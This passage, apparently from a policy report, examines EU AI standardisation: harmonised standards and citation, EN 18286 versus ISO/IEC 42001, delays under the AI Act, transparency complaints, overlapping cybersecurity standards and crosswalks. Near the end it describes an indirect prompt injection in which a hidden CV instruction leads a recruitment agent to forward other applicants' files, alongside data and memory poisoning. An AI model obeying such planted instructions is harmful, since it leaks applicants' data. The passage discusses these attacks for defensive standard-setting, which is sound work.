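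Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses with articles of the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) calls this mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity", because a vague one invites litigation. In other fields the Commission often hires consultants to check finished standards, but for AI it uses its own staff, who work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should fit the legislation, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce.

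If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This step, called citation, is separate from publication, when CEN and CENELEC release the text and companies can buy it. A company may follow a published standard before citation but gains no legal advantage by doing so.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One follows a cited standard on data quality, and the other uses its own method. An authority inspecting the first company must presume that it meets the Act's data requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The second company has to justify its method point by point, even if its data is equally good. The presumption can be rebutted, and it does not extend to requirements outside the standard, such as human oversight.

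The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard that falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

### How ISO and IEC texts become European standards

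CEN and CENELEC can share the work of writing standards with ISO and IEC. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 governs cooperation between IEC and CENELEC. Under both, one side can lead the drafting of a text while the members of both organisations vote on it in parallel. The European side can also adopt a finished international standard, which then carries the prefix EN, for European standard, before its ISO or IEC number. Bisconti and Galisai see the Vienna Agreement as a way to reduce divergence and help European companies operate abroad.

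JTC 21 has taken over several of SC 42's documents in this way. They include:

- EN ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms
- EN ISO/IEC 23053, which describes the parts of a machine-learning system
- EN ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks
- EN ISO/IEC 8183, which describes the life cycle of data
- EN ISO/IEC 25059, which lists the qualities by which to judge an AI system
- technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks.

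Europe and the rest of the world therefore share much of their vocabulary, the first of the three levels of consistency. But most of these documents define, describe or advise. A company cannot show it has met a legal duty by following a glossary, and a standard full of recommendations gives an inspector little to check. Adopting a standard also has no legal effect under the AI Act unless the Commission cites it.

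ISO/IEC 42001 was a more serious candidate, because it contains requirements and auditors already certify companies against it. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which sounds much like the AI management system in ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission examined whether the standard could meet this requirement and decided that it could not, because it found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for.

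### Whose risk the two standards manage

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation starts from its own AI objectives and judges risks against criteria it sets itself. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, and Article 9 applies this definition to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The difference matters when harm to people costs the company little. Suppose the ranking software rejects qualified applicants over 55 more often than younger ones, but few of the older applicants find out. The company expects two complaints a year at €10,000 each, and a fix would cost €200,000. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it has to record the consequences for applicants, but its own criteria could allow it to accept the risk. Under the Act, the provider has to reduce the risk to applicants through design as far as is technically feasible, however little complaints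 cost the company, and any remaining risk has to be acceptable.

A conscientious company could set criteria under ISO/IEC 42001 that put applicants first, and its system might then satisfy much of the Act. But the presumption of conformity applies to every company that follows a standard, including those that choose the weakest criteria it permits. The Commission therefore had good reason to reject a standard that lets companies set their own criteria.

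JTC 21 wrote EN 18286:2026 for Article 17 instead. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), who work for the British certification company BSI, compared the two standards in *EN 18286* in July 2026, partly on the basis of the final draft. They found that the European standard even defines quality differently. In ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, quality depends on the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286 it depends on meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, so the definition covers people who never bought the software, such as applicants.

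The table compares both standards with the thirteen elements of Article 17, combining related elements. The clause numbers for EN 18286 come from the BSI comparison.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including which technical standards to apply | No equivalent | Compliance strategy (4.4) |
| Procedures for design, development, quality control and testing | Requirements for processes; the organisation selects controls and test criteria | Requirements and checks for each AI system (8.3, 8.4) |
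| Data management | Controls that the organisation may omit if it gives a reason | Required procedures (8.5) |
| The risk management system of Article 9 | Risk assessment against the organisation's own criteria | Risk in the product's life cycle (clause 8); a separate standard will set the detailed method |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system in use (9.4) |
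| Reporting of serious incidents to authorities | Control on telling users about incidents; no procedure for this legal duty | Reporting procedure (9.5) |
| Communication with authorities, assessors and customers | General requirements only | Procedure for regulatory communication (7.3.3) |
| Record-keeping | Close match | Similar rules, plus technical documentation for each system (8.7) |
| Resources | Close match for general support | Support (clause 7) |
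| Responsibilities of managers and staff | Close match | Management responsibility (clause 5) |

A company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system could reuse its policies, internal audits, training and document control. It would have to add most of the procedures for individual products, which in EN 18286 resemble those in ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. EN 18286 also requires evidence for each high-risk system the company provides.

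BSI sells audits and training for ISO/IEC 42001 and has an interest in selling them for EN 18286, so it benefits if companies believe they need both standards. One of its slides also claims that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will have to undergo third-party assessment, but Article 43 lets providers in most Annex III categories assess themselves. BSI's comparison still matches the Commission's conclusion on the main point, and the wording of Article 17 supports that conclusion.

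EN 18286 is less useful outside the EU because it fits EU law so closely. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider without high-risk systems, about 47 per cent of the standard's clauses apply unchanged and 37 per cent apply after some reinterpretation. The other 16 per cent, on matters such as regulatory strategy and post-market monitoring, do not apply. Some clauses would likewise not apply to a Brazilian company with no customers in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001 omits such duties partly because it has to work in countries whose laws differ.

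Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or refer to international clauses where possible and add their own only where EU law has no international counterpart. This would limit duplication for companies. World trade law also allows such additions, and the EU could cite the Commission's finding on ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence if another country complained.

### Missed deadlines and the amended Act

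The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first standardisation request for AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

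Part of the delay arises because AI is hard to standardize. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs stable methods that independent people can apply with the same result, while an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Companies also update their models often and may not control the data behind them. General standards cannot set one acceptable error rate, since a rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. The Network's institutes ran into several of the same difficulties in their joint tests, even though they did not have to write a text that a court might interpret.

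The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

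A month later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Most of these rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without any harmonised standards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said "This is not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

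Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. In its second recital, the legislators say that the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

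| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

These dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if some standards are still missing. The delay gives companies more time to prepare and CEN and CENELEC more time to finish the standards. But people who apply for jobs or loans through high-risk systems have to wait longer for the Act's protections, although the EU's laws on discrimination and data protection already cover them.

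CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but neither adoption nor publication gave companies a presumption of conformity. That required a citation in the Official Journal, which the Commission made through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took legal effect on 14 October, nearly 41 months after the first request and about a year and a half after the first deadline. A provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox.

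The rest of the programme is unfinished. In the table, the prefix "pr" marks a draft European standard, and the status is as of 21 October 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
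| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

With EN 18286, a provider can show that it has the right procedures for managing data and testing accuracy, but it has no harmonised standard for deciding whether the data or the accuracy is good enough. The software company in the earlier example would have a presumption of conformity for its quality management system but would still have to justify its product on every other requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration for now.

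### Why general-purpose models have a code instead

The Act also covers general-purpose AI models. A harmonised standard for these models would give a presumption of conformity too, but none exists. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not asked for one as of October 2026. The Commission points companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

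Timing explains much of this choice. The rules for these models applied from 2 August 2025. In September 2024 the Commission convened independent experts to write the code, and they finished it in July 2025. A formal standard could hardly have gone through drafting, enquiry and citation in ten months, given how long EN 18286 took. Methods for testing the most capable models were also unsettled, and a code is easier to revise than a European standard.

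Under Article 53 of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but only the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore decide that a code signatory's measures are insufficient without first rebutting a presumption. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

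One reason to withhold the presumption of conformity from the code is that no group of countries approved it under rules comparable to those of CEN and CENELEC, although its drafters consulted companies, academics and civil society. Withholding it also gives the Commission more flexibility while testing methods change. Developers have less certainty as a result, which gives them a reason to want a standard eventually.

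### Objections to the European system

In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that the bodies writing these standards seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A standard on bias, for example, may have to settle how large a difference between the rejection rates of men and women is tolerable. Engineers can measure the difference, but whether to tolerate it is a political and legal question, and voters cannot remove the members of a standards committee.

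In answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) conceded that fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". Its main reply is that it reviews each standard before citation and can refuse it, and that Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Trade unions and groups for consumers, small companies and the environment also follow the work in JTC 21. The reply is most convincing for drafts that plainly contradict the law. When the Act is vague, the Commission has no legal criterion for rejecting one reasonable limit on bias in favour of another.

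Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own rules, called common specifications, if standards arrive late or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. These also give a presumption of conformity. Elected governments would have more say over them, since member states vote on them in committee. But the Commission would take on a large technical task and lose some of the experience that companies bring to JTC 21. In February 2026 it had no plans to use Article 41, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime.

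The system is also slow, as the missed deadlines show, although EN 18286 was quick for a European standard. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The proposal includes clearer deadlines and more use of alternative technical specifications. Even four years would be too long for the AI Act, whose first request for standards allowed about two. Legislators could wait to set start dates until the standards are ready, but then a slow committee could delay the law.

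The emergency measures of October 2025 sped up the work but reduced participation. A small group took over drafts that larger groups had been writing. Where CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, so a flaw that an objector correctly identified could still end up in a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry stays open to all members and stakeholders. The enquiry does stay open, but it offers less protection when comments cannot change the text until after publication.

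### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's request

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025 was mainly about secrecy. The group wanted the public to see who sits on JTC 21 and whom they represent, as well as agendas, minutes and working documents. CEN and CENELEC rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or each other's affiliation, when they use information from outside the official minutes. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, so even Commission officials cannot use it to check whether a consultant works for a particular company.

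The group also relied on *Public.Resource.Org*, a March 2024 Court of Justice ruling that found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

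The Commission replied that it did accept responsibility for detailed monitoring and for the final check, but not for the technical content. It then gave several reasons for keeping the documents closed:

- A draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to it.
- Disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.
- Its department for digital policy did not hold the agendas, minutes or affiliations that the group had requested.
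- Rules on conflicts of interest like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

The legal argument about drafts is plausible, but Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The argument also means that the public gains a right to read the text only after the important choices have been made. The claim not to hold the documents is weaker, because the Commission itself says that five officials in its AI Office have access to the JTC 21 folders. CEN and CENELEC could address conflicts of interest by publishing affiliations, without excluding anyone.

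The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. On transparency, however, she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies more open, and she added a series of suggestions.

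Two days later she made the request public in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission cannot simply rewrite the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. But it can set conditions in its standardisation requests, and its request for AI standards already requires both organisations to report every six months on who takes part. The proposed Standardisation Regulation also aims to increase transparency and to make some of the standards cited in EU law free to read, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it.

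## How one requirement comes to be written several times

Between December 2025 and October 2026, ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC each released a document on protecting AI systems from attack. All three cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A developer that sells software inside and outside Europe may have reason to follow all of them, and it has to find out how much of the work it can do once for all three.

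### Three documents on AI cybersecurity

SC 27, the information security committee, began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, dates its publication to 14 October 2026. The standard offers information and advice to any organisation that develops or uses AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, it covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, the damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The guide adds that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks that concern a system's owner and pays little attention to accidents, insiders or threats that AI poses to other people.

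techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says that the ETSI standard, EN 304 223, builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI published the text as a Technical Specification in April 2025 and as a European standard that December. The standard's list of roles still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently left over from the British document.

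ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Provisions with "shall" are requirements, and those with "should" are recommendations. They apply to developers, operators and whoever controls the data, but not to academics who build systems only for research. European countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard brings no presumption of conformity.

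CEN and CENELEC drafted prEN 18282 at the European Commission's request. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the British standards body's call for comments on the original proposal, quotes the request, which sought measures against malicious outsiders who try to alter an AI system's use, behaviour or performance. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act and applies to high-risk systems, though developers of other systems may also use it. The public enquiry closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry by the German standards body DIN.

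The request that BSI quotes also covers attacks on the IT infrastructure an AI system runs on, whereas the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The Commission has since revised its request. If the new version still includes infrastructure, CEN and CENELEC will have to show that another standard covers it.

| | ISO/IEC 27090 | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | No government; ISO and IEC members took it on | No EU institution; it builds on a British government code | European Commission |
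| Legal basis | None | None | Article 15(5) of the AI Act |
| Scope | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | AI systems, except those built only for research | High-risk AI systems; optional for others |
| Form | Guidance | Requirements and recommendations | Requirements |
| Status | Published October 2026 | Published December 2025 | Draft; enquiry closed July 2026 |
| Means of checking | None, as it sets no requirements | Companion document, TS 104 216, on evaluating conformity | Tests and acceptance criteria in the draft; conformity assessment under the Act |

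Timing accounts for part of the overlap. SC 27 had been working for about two years before JTC 21 proposed its own standard, which drew on the March 2024 text of the AI Act. ETSI published its first version while both committees were still drafting, and none of the three could simply wait for another's finished text.

The documents also serve different purposes. CEN and CENELEC could not have used ISO/IEC 27090 alone, because it contains only advice. EN 304 223 contains requirements, but it spreads them over several kinds of organisation and often lets each organisation decide how much protection is enough. The Commission would probably have raised the same objection to this as it did to ISO/IEC 42001.

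### One poisoned data set

Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants trains its model on CVs from public websites, and someone plants several hundred fake CVs there so that the model learns to favour graduates of one college.

Under EN 304 223, the company must analyse the threats to its system, and this analysis should cover data poisoning. It must check and clean the data when it designs the model and whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback. ETSI warns that developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. The company therefore has to document how it obtained public data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. The record should include the address of each page and the time of collection, so that if someone later reports that a website was poisoned, the company can check whether it used that site. The model also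 needs a security assessment before release, and the customers who run the software should search their logs for signs of poisoning.

These provisions do not specify how thorough the checks have to be. A company applies a check whether it reads a hundred CVs out of a million or runs every CV through a program that looks for suspicious patterns.

ISO/IEC 27090 explains poisoning and sets out possible defences. An annex shows which stages of a system's life and which assets each attack affects. This would help the company with the threat analysis that EN 304 223 requires, but it does not have to follow any of the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090.

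The European draft is more detailed, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving data poisoning and for limiting its effects. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria, documentation and testing a system's resistance to poisoning. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough, which would go further than ETSI's text. The free preview shows only the headings of these clauses, so it is unclear how strict the criteria are. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the introduction allows the provider to use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

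The company can probably do most of the practical work once. The ETSI provisions do not appear to prevent it from also following the European draft, and the ISO/IEC advice is compatible with both. The principles of the ISO, IEC and ITU coordination group allow this kind of overlap because the requirements do not conflict. But the company may still have to present the same work in different forms to an inspector under the AI Act, a customer whose contract names EN 304 223, and another whose questionnaire follows ISO/IEC 27090. It also has to obtain the texts. ETSI's is free, but DIN charges from €149.80 for the European draft.

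The definitions of data poisoning also differ. ETSI limits it to malicious data in training datasets. The European draft adapts its definition from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and includes data that a system looks up while it is running. If the ranking software consults an online list of accredited colleges and an attacker adds a fake one, that is data poisoning under the European definition but not under ETSI's. The European draft is also internally inconsistent, since its scope clause describes data poisoning as an attack on the training dataset.

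Overlapping documents can all give little attention to the same threat, as three of them do with attacks by employees. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards insiders, and the European draft defines cybersecurity as protection against "malicious third parties". ETSI's provisions on access to data and models would make an insider's attack harder, but its principle on raising awareness of threats does not single out insiders.

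### What a crosswalk shows

Companies often use crosswalks to avoid doing the same work twice. NIST hosts one that connects ISO/IEC 42001 with its own AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from 2023. Microsoft supplied it. The method has four steps:

1. List the items in one document. The AI RMF has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides them into numbered outcomes.
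2. Look for the clauses of the other document that deal with the same subject as each outcome.
3. Put the matches side by side in a row.
4. Use the rows to find work that already exists. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can see which of its documents might support each outcome in the AI RMF.

Outcome Measure 2.7, on cybersecurity, is that the organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. The crosswalk matches it with seven parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The right-hand column of the row gives invented examples of evidence.

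| Matched part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence a company might have |
|---|---|
| B.2.3 Alignment with other organisational policies | A note that the AI policy is consistent with the security policy |
| B.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities | A list of who is responsible for security |
| B.5.2 Impact assessment process | A written procedure |
| B.6.1.2 Objectives for responsible development | A statement that systems should be secure |
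| B.6.2.3 Documentation of design and development | Design documents |
| B.7.2 Data for development | A procedure for handling training data |
| B.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | A statement for staff who use the system |

A company could have everything in the right-hand column without testing whether an attacker can manipulate its system. The ISO/IEC clause on verification and validation is the most likely to lead to such a test, but the crosswalk lists it in the rows on reliability and safety, not in the row on security. A matched row is therefore evidence that somebody found the subjects related, though this does not establish that meeting the requirements on one side also meets those on the other.

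Requirements that look closely matched can still be met with different evidence. Measure 2.11 calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The crosswalk matches it with two ISO/IEC clauses on assessing a system's impact on individuals and on society. One company might meet those clauses by comparing rejection rates for men and women, which would also give it figures to show for Measure 2.11. Another might meet them by holding a meeting and writing down its concerns, and would have no such figures.

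Matched requirements can also differ in strictness. Most of the matches point to Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, which gives guidance on controls that a company may omit if it gives a reason. A certified company may therefore have no control in place for some rows of the table.

The crosswalk also has clerical errors. It titles clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, and refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the published standard. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the page that lists it, says that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other. NIST staff check that submissions describe the AI RMF accurately, but NIST does not promise to check how they describe the other document. Its rules require that document to be free, but ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, so many readers cannot check the right-hand side of the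 table without paying.

Crosswalks also need updating. In January 2023, NIST published one for ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, based on a final draft, and a revised version replaced it in August 2025. Japan's AI safety institute and NIST first compared the terminology of their documents, in April 2024, and then published a comparison of concepts in September. That order makes sense, because a match between two clauses means little if they use the same word for different things.

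A more informative mapping could specify in each row whether one clause covers another completely, covers part of it or only concerns the same subject. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes an approach, developed for cybersecurity and privacy, that can record relationships between concepts in varying detail and in machine-readable form. Such a mapping takes more work to write, and two experts may still disagree about how much of a clause is covered.

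### Three words with several meanings

Different definitions can make the same requirement apply to different products or call for different tests. The ISO/IEC entries in the table come from ISO/IEC 22989, ISO/IEC 42001 and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1.

| Term | ISO/IEC | OECD AI Principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | An engineered system that produces outputs for objectives that people define | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives | Close to the OECD's, with autonomy as part of the definition |
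| Risk | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | No definition | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance under any circumstances | Functioning appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions | No definition; systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |

A spreadsheet that gives each job applicant five points for a degree and two for every year of experience fits a literal reading of the ISO/IEC wording, because it is an engineered system that produces recommendations for an objective people have defined. It does not infer anything, though, and the recitals of the AI Act exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A company could therefore apply EN 304 223, which uses the ISO/IEC wording, to a product that the Act does not cover.

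CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 22989, but prEN 18282 takes its definition of "AI system" from the EU AI Act. It still takes its definition of "inference" from ISO/IEC 22989.

The European draft also contains two definitions of risk, one from the AI Act and one, for cybersecurity risk, from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The second concerns loss or disruption caused by an incident, and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation. An assessor who relied on that note could rate poisoning that harms job applicants as minor because it costs the company little. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same problem. EN 304 223 allows operators to choose controls partly by cost and "corporate risk tolerance", which makes a low rating even easier to defend.

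Robustness is the least settled of the three terms. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a definition such as "any circumstances" is too abstract to test. They say a developer must first specify what should remain stable and under which disturbances. Their example is a video filter for children, where letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. If poor image quality made the filter block more harmless videos but let through no more harmful ones, it would still be robust for its purpose. A shop might also accept false alarms from a system for spotting shoplifters in order to miss fewer thieves.

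According to one paper, Article 15 of the AI Act gives no metrics or thresholds for robustness, and general standards will probably leave too much open as well. The paper recommends adding specific standards for particular uses. These could make requirements more precise, but would also increase the number of documents and the chance that some overlap.

European legislation and computer science also define robustness differently. Researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to inputs manipulated to mislead a model. The AI Act puts such attacks under cybersecurity and puts errors and faults under robustness, so JTC 21 is writing separate standards for the two. A developer who changes a few pixels to see whether an image system fails may therefore find the same test listed under "robustness" in one catalogue and "cybersecurity" in another.

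### A study of more than 500 standards

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) counts 517 entries from the database of the United Kingdom's AI Standards Hub by industry, topic, type of standard and issuing body. ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU each account for more than 50. The number of different standards is lower than 517 because the database lists some versions separately. Some entries also lack information because the standards are at an early stage.

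The total also depends on what counts as an AI standard. Faveri and colleagues cite a data set of more than 1,400 standards, including non-technical ones and ones that are only related to AI.

The count shows that there are many standards on many subjects, but not how many duplicate one another. Schiff did not compare the 517 texts clause by clause. He derived the five difficulties in the table mainly from earlier research and examples. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the cybersecurity documents.

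| Difficulty | Schiff's explanation | In AI cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Turning social ideas into technical requirements | People disagree about what fairness or transparency means, and a single metric cannot settle it | Milder, as nobody defends data poisoning, but how much protection is enough remains open |
| Voluntary standards | Companies can choose the easy parts or claim compliance without changing much | Applies to ISO/IEC 27090 and EN 304 223 |
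| Overlap and competition | Organisations don't know which documents to follow, and each one refers to others | Three documents on poisoning; EN 304 223 alone refers to 25 others |
| Slow updates | AI changes faster than committees can agree | ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years |
| Disagreement between interests and countries | Companies, civil society and governments want different rules | The EU needs a text that fits its own law |

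Schiff's best example of confusion comes from a single organisation, IEEE, which has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series on ethical design and a separate certification programme. He found no tool to help a company choose between them. Some of the standards require the reader to follow other standards, which in turn require more, and he thinks many organisations probably do not follow the whole chain.

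Schiff's chapter also cites an earlier study that found more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop. Laptops work because most of these standards cover different parts or connections, so one company can apply them all without answering the same question twice. The number of documents therefore matters less than whether they overlap. Schiff agrees that some variety is useful, for example between industries.

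Even a specialist can be wrong about how the documents relate. Schiff cites ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that may give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, although the Commission had ruled this out.

### AI agents

The same pattern is beginning with AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor the draft European standards define an agent. The Act does not mention agents, but it applies to them because they count as AI systems. They work with some autonomy and can change their surroundings, for instance by sending an email or making a payment. The draft standards on human oversight, risk management and security (prEN 18282) each cover part of the subject.

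Agents are hard to secure because an attacker can hide instructions in the material they read, as in the Network's fraud tests. Suppose the recruitment company turns its ranking software into an agent that reads CVs, emails applicants and books interviews. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to forward the other applicants' documents. If the only safeguard is another instruction to the model, the hidden text may override it. It is safer to limit the agent's permissions outside the model, so that it can book interviews but cannot forward files.

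EN 304 223 already requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The European draft defines the hidden-instruction attack as "indirect prompt injection" and has a clause on threats to generative AI, but no heading in it mentions agents. Nannini and colleagues regard limiting permissions outside the model as a central challenge that a standard on Article 15 will have to address. They also conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour changes over time in ways the provider cannot trace.

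Other organisations are working on parts of the same problem:

- ITU launched a focus group on identity and trust for AI agents in July 2026. In the recruitment example, a calendar service would need to know which agent is asking for an appointment and for whom it is acting.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published advice on autonomous agents. Its threats include false identities, agents that gain more permissions than they should, and data poisoning through an agent's memory.
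- OWASP, a community of software security specialists, has published a classification of threats to agents and a list of the ten most important risks.

ENISA's advice is close to the European draft but not identical, according to Nannini and colleagues. Poisoning through memory shows how differences could arise. An agent may keep notes from one task to the next, and an attacker could plant a false one. The European draft would count this as data poisoning because its definition includes data that a system retrieves, but ETSI's definition would leave it out because the notes are not a training dataset.

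Some coordination has begun with vocabulary. A February 2026 OECD paper compares definitions of agentic AI with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. Nannini and colleagues find that the characteristics the OECD paper uses to distinguish agents, such as autonomy and the ability to adapt, align closely with the AI Act. A shared description would help committees recognise when they are writing about the same thing, but they would still need to decide which of them should write the requirements. ITU has not settled that question even among its own study groups.

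Committees could also use each other's findings, but the timing has made this difficult. Nannini and colleagues note that OWASP's work on agents appeared too late for the January 2026 working draft of prEN 18282. Anyone could have raised that work during the enquiry in the summer. If the emergency procedure applies to this draft, such comments will have to wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC say JTC 21 will start preparing that version immediately after publication.

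## National strategies and unequal access to standards committees

Governments as well as companies care which committee writes the requirements for AI agents. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), many governments are increasingly interested in information technology standards because society relies more on the technology, and they are concerned about its trustworthiness and its costs to society. Governments also have an economic interest, because a standard can make it cheaper for one country's companies than for another's to compete for worldwide spending on information technology, which the plan puts at more than $5.1 trillion in 2024.

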